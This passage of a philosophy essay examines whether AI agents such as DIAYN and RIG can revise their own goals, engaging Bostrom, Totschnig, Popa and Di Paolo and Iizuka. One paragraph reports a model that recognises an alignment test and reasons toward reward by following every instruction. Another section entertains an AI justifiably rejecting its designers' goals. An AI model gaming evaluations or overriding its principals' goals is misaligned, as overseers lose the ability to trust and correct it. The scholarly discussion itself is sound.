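The mutual information objective favors keeping the ant's poses, while the distance objective favors walking. The ant needs some further consideration, such as which skills have helped it with the problems it has met, to have a reason for switching objectives. It must then act on its conclusion, even while the old objective still rewards posing. The switch should also depend on that reason. If experimenters changed the problems so that poses were more useful, the ant should keep its poses, whereas an ant that switched objectives at random would switch as often as before.

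Designers would probably supply the further consideration an agent uses to assess its goals, much as parents supply a child's first values. That doesn't rule out the agent as the author of its goals. But if the agent could never criticize that consideration, it would be a higher objective, and the agent would have revised only the goals beneath it.

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that "agentic" AI systems, which plan and act over long periods, can already represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. The paper describes this with a "recursive goal-maintenance equation". Recursion alone is not enough for this, since RIG also feeds its results back into its goals. Haidemariam's stronger claim is that these systems reason about their own criteria of evaluation. That would be revision if they acted on the result, but showing that they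 do requires an experiment, not just a theory.

Some language models reason about how people are testing or training them. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of alignment, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that it will earn reward by following every instruction. Such a model represents a standard that it expects its trainers to apply, which RIG and DIAYN cannot do. But working out what earns reward is different from asking whether it should be rewarded, so this doesn't show that the model could assess its own goals or reject them. OpenAI's researchers also found that this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

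### Whether an AI could change its final goal

Some researchers argue that a rational agent would never revise its highest goal. Nick Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. The AI judges every action by how many paper clips it will produce. Giving up this goal would lead to fewer paper clips, so the AI has no reason to change it, however intelligent it becomes. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and makes two replies.

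The first is that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. If the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who might use a clip, it is unclear whether the objects it goes on making still count as paper clips. Precise definitions don't remove the problem entirely, because they also rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone today who had been given an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, would have to decide what to do with that instruction. Totschnig concludes that an agent which reinterprets its goal as it learns is, for practical purposes, determining the goal itself.

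This reply shows that an agent's goals may drift unpredictably, but not that the agent revises them. When RIG retrains its VAE, the code (0.3, 0.8) may come to stand for a different position of the puck without the robot having considered whether the new position is a better goal. An AI that deliberately asked how it ought to interpret its instructions would be closer to what Totschnig has in mind, but then its ability to ask would matter more than the change in meaning.

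Totschnig's other reply is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that there is reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that it considered valid. Totschnig calls this argument "incontrovertible", but it assumes that an agent will care if it sees no justification for its goal. Frankfurt's rational wanton could understand justification perfectly and still not care whether its goals were justified.

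The disagreement resembles one that Watson describes between Hume and Plato. For Hume, reason establishes facts and works out how to satisfy desires we already have. For Plato, reason also judges what is good, and those judgements can move us to act. Totschnig's argument works for an AI that reasons as Plato describes, while the finality argument assumes one that reasons as Hume describes. Engineers could perhaps build either. The finality argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI that can revise its final goal, but Totschnig doesn't show that every general AI can.

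Totschnig also objects that believers in the finality argument imagine future AI as being like today's machines. Segerdahl (2022) replies that participants in the discussion assume we should project some image of ourselves onto future AI, and disagree only about which one.

Dennis (2020), in the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, objects to the finality argument on different grounds. The argument requires an agent that predicts perfectly and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Real agents have imperfect models and limited time, and may accept an action that is good enough, so they could change their own goals. Some of these changes would be accidental, and an accidental change would not make the agent the author of its new goal.

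Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. An AI whose fixed aim is to serve humanity might make paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then choose something else to make. Many people would call it fully autonomous. This is a good reason to allow for degrees of endorsement, since the AI assesses making paper clips against a goal it considers more important. The arm that stops choosing easy goals also assesses its goals, but it considers only recent progress. Neither agent can question its highest standard, but deciding what serves humanity takes so much judgement that the AI makes most of the interesting choices itself.

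### Popa on human goals

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that any goals an AI sets for itself are sub-goals of something people want. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from its biology, whereas an AI's goals come from a research programme. Scientists might give artificial organisms the ability to reproduce, for example, only because this is cheaper than making each generation from scratch. Popa accepts that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense, since they act by themselves according to goals or norms, but holds that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own.

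RIG fits this description very well, because its imagined goals are practice for goals that users will set.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. Suppose a robot toy learns to entertain a child by racing around the flat, and injures the child. Popa holds the designers responsible, because they gave the robot the goal of entertaining children and should have made it respect another norm, the child's safety. If we considered only what the robot had learned, nobody might seem responsible.

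This account explains convincingly why people remain responsible for their machines, but it is less convincing as an argument that the goals can't also belong to the machines. Farmers breed cows for milk, but a cow's hunger is not merely a sub-goal of theirs. Popa could answer that cows had biological goals before anyone farmed them. But parents may raise a child to take over the family business, and the child may later examine that goal and adopt it. The goal then serves the parents' purpose and is also the child's own. Frankfurt's example of the two switches shows how a robot's designers could be fully responsible even if the robot were too.

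Popa's approach would also make it hard to recognise when a machine has revised its goals. In Popa's examples, a machine that departs from its designers' goals has malfunctioned and needs better design or training. That is reasonable for a toy that hurts a child, and for any current system that cannot explain or defend what it does. But if an AI had good reasons for rejecting its goal, the rejection would still count as a malfunction under this approach. Popa's argument is therefore strongest for agents such as RIG, which cannot reject their goals.

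### A say in its own organisation

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, set a more basic condition. They hold that a system with "no say" in its own organisation can only follow the design it was given, like a train on its track, however adaptable its behaviour is. An autonomous system consists of interdependent processes that together keep the system distinct from its surroundings and would tend to run down if separated. Living cells are the clearest example.

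Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent to show the problem with an alternative approach, in which an agent gives itself instructions. The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. At first it took instructions from an outside signal, catching circles when the signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. The best agents succeeded over 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons, whose output depends on both what the agent sees and the circuit's own rhythm. The agent now catches a circle on one occasion and avoids it on another, so it seems to choose its own goals.

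Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this is autonomy, because the circuit could just as well be in another room and send its instructions by remote control. DIAYN and RIG are open to the same criticism, and perhaps a stronger one. The program that draws DIAYN's labels doesn't respond to what the robot sees, and an experimenter supplies the goals during RIG's tests without changing the policy.

Their second model has no separate part that sets goals. A simulated robot can approach either of two lights, and each choice corresponds to a different range of stable activity in the robot's network. When the activity leaves these ranges, the network's connections change until the activity is stable again. Over 100 trials, the robot preferred light B for the first 25, then light A for about 35, before switching again. At times it approached its preferred light wherever the experimenters put the two lights,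 while at other times its choice depended on where the lights were.

Di Paolo and Iizuka consider this closer to autonomy but not genuine autonomy, partly because the designers fixed the ranges of stable activity in advance. They don't rule out artificial autonomy, but think designers should create conditions in which a system can organise itself rather than specify what it does. This may take more skilled intervention. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, robots had to learn whether a light marked the location of a target or a place far from it. Robots rewarded only for finding the target ignored the light and succeeded half the time. They learned to use the light only after the experimenters temporarily rewarded approaching it.

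Self-organisation is not enough for endorsement. A bacterium maintains itself and has a stake in what happens to it, but it cannot consider whether survival is worth pursuing. In Frankfurt's terms, it is at most a wanton. It is less clear whether endorsement requires self-organisation, and Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether higher forms of autonomy could exist without a body that builds itself.

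Their remote-control test is useful even to someone who rejects the biological condition. If engineers gave DIAYN a module that occasionally replaced its objective, the module could be in another room, and the robot would only have a new source of instructions. The objection would be weaker if the module's standards came from what the robot had learned, and if its decisions affected the standards it used the next time. Moving the module to another room would then make little difference, because its decisions would still depend on the rest of the robot.
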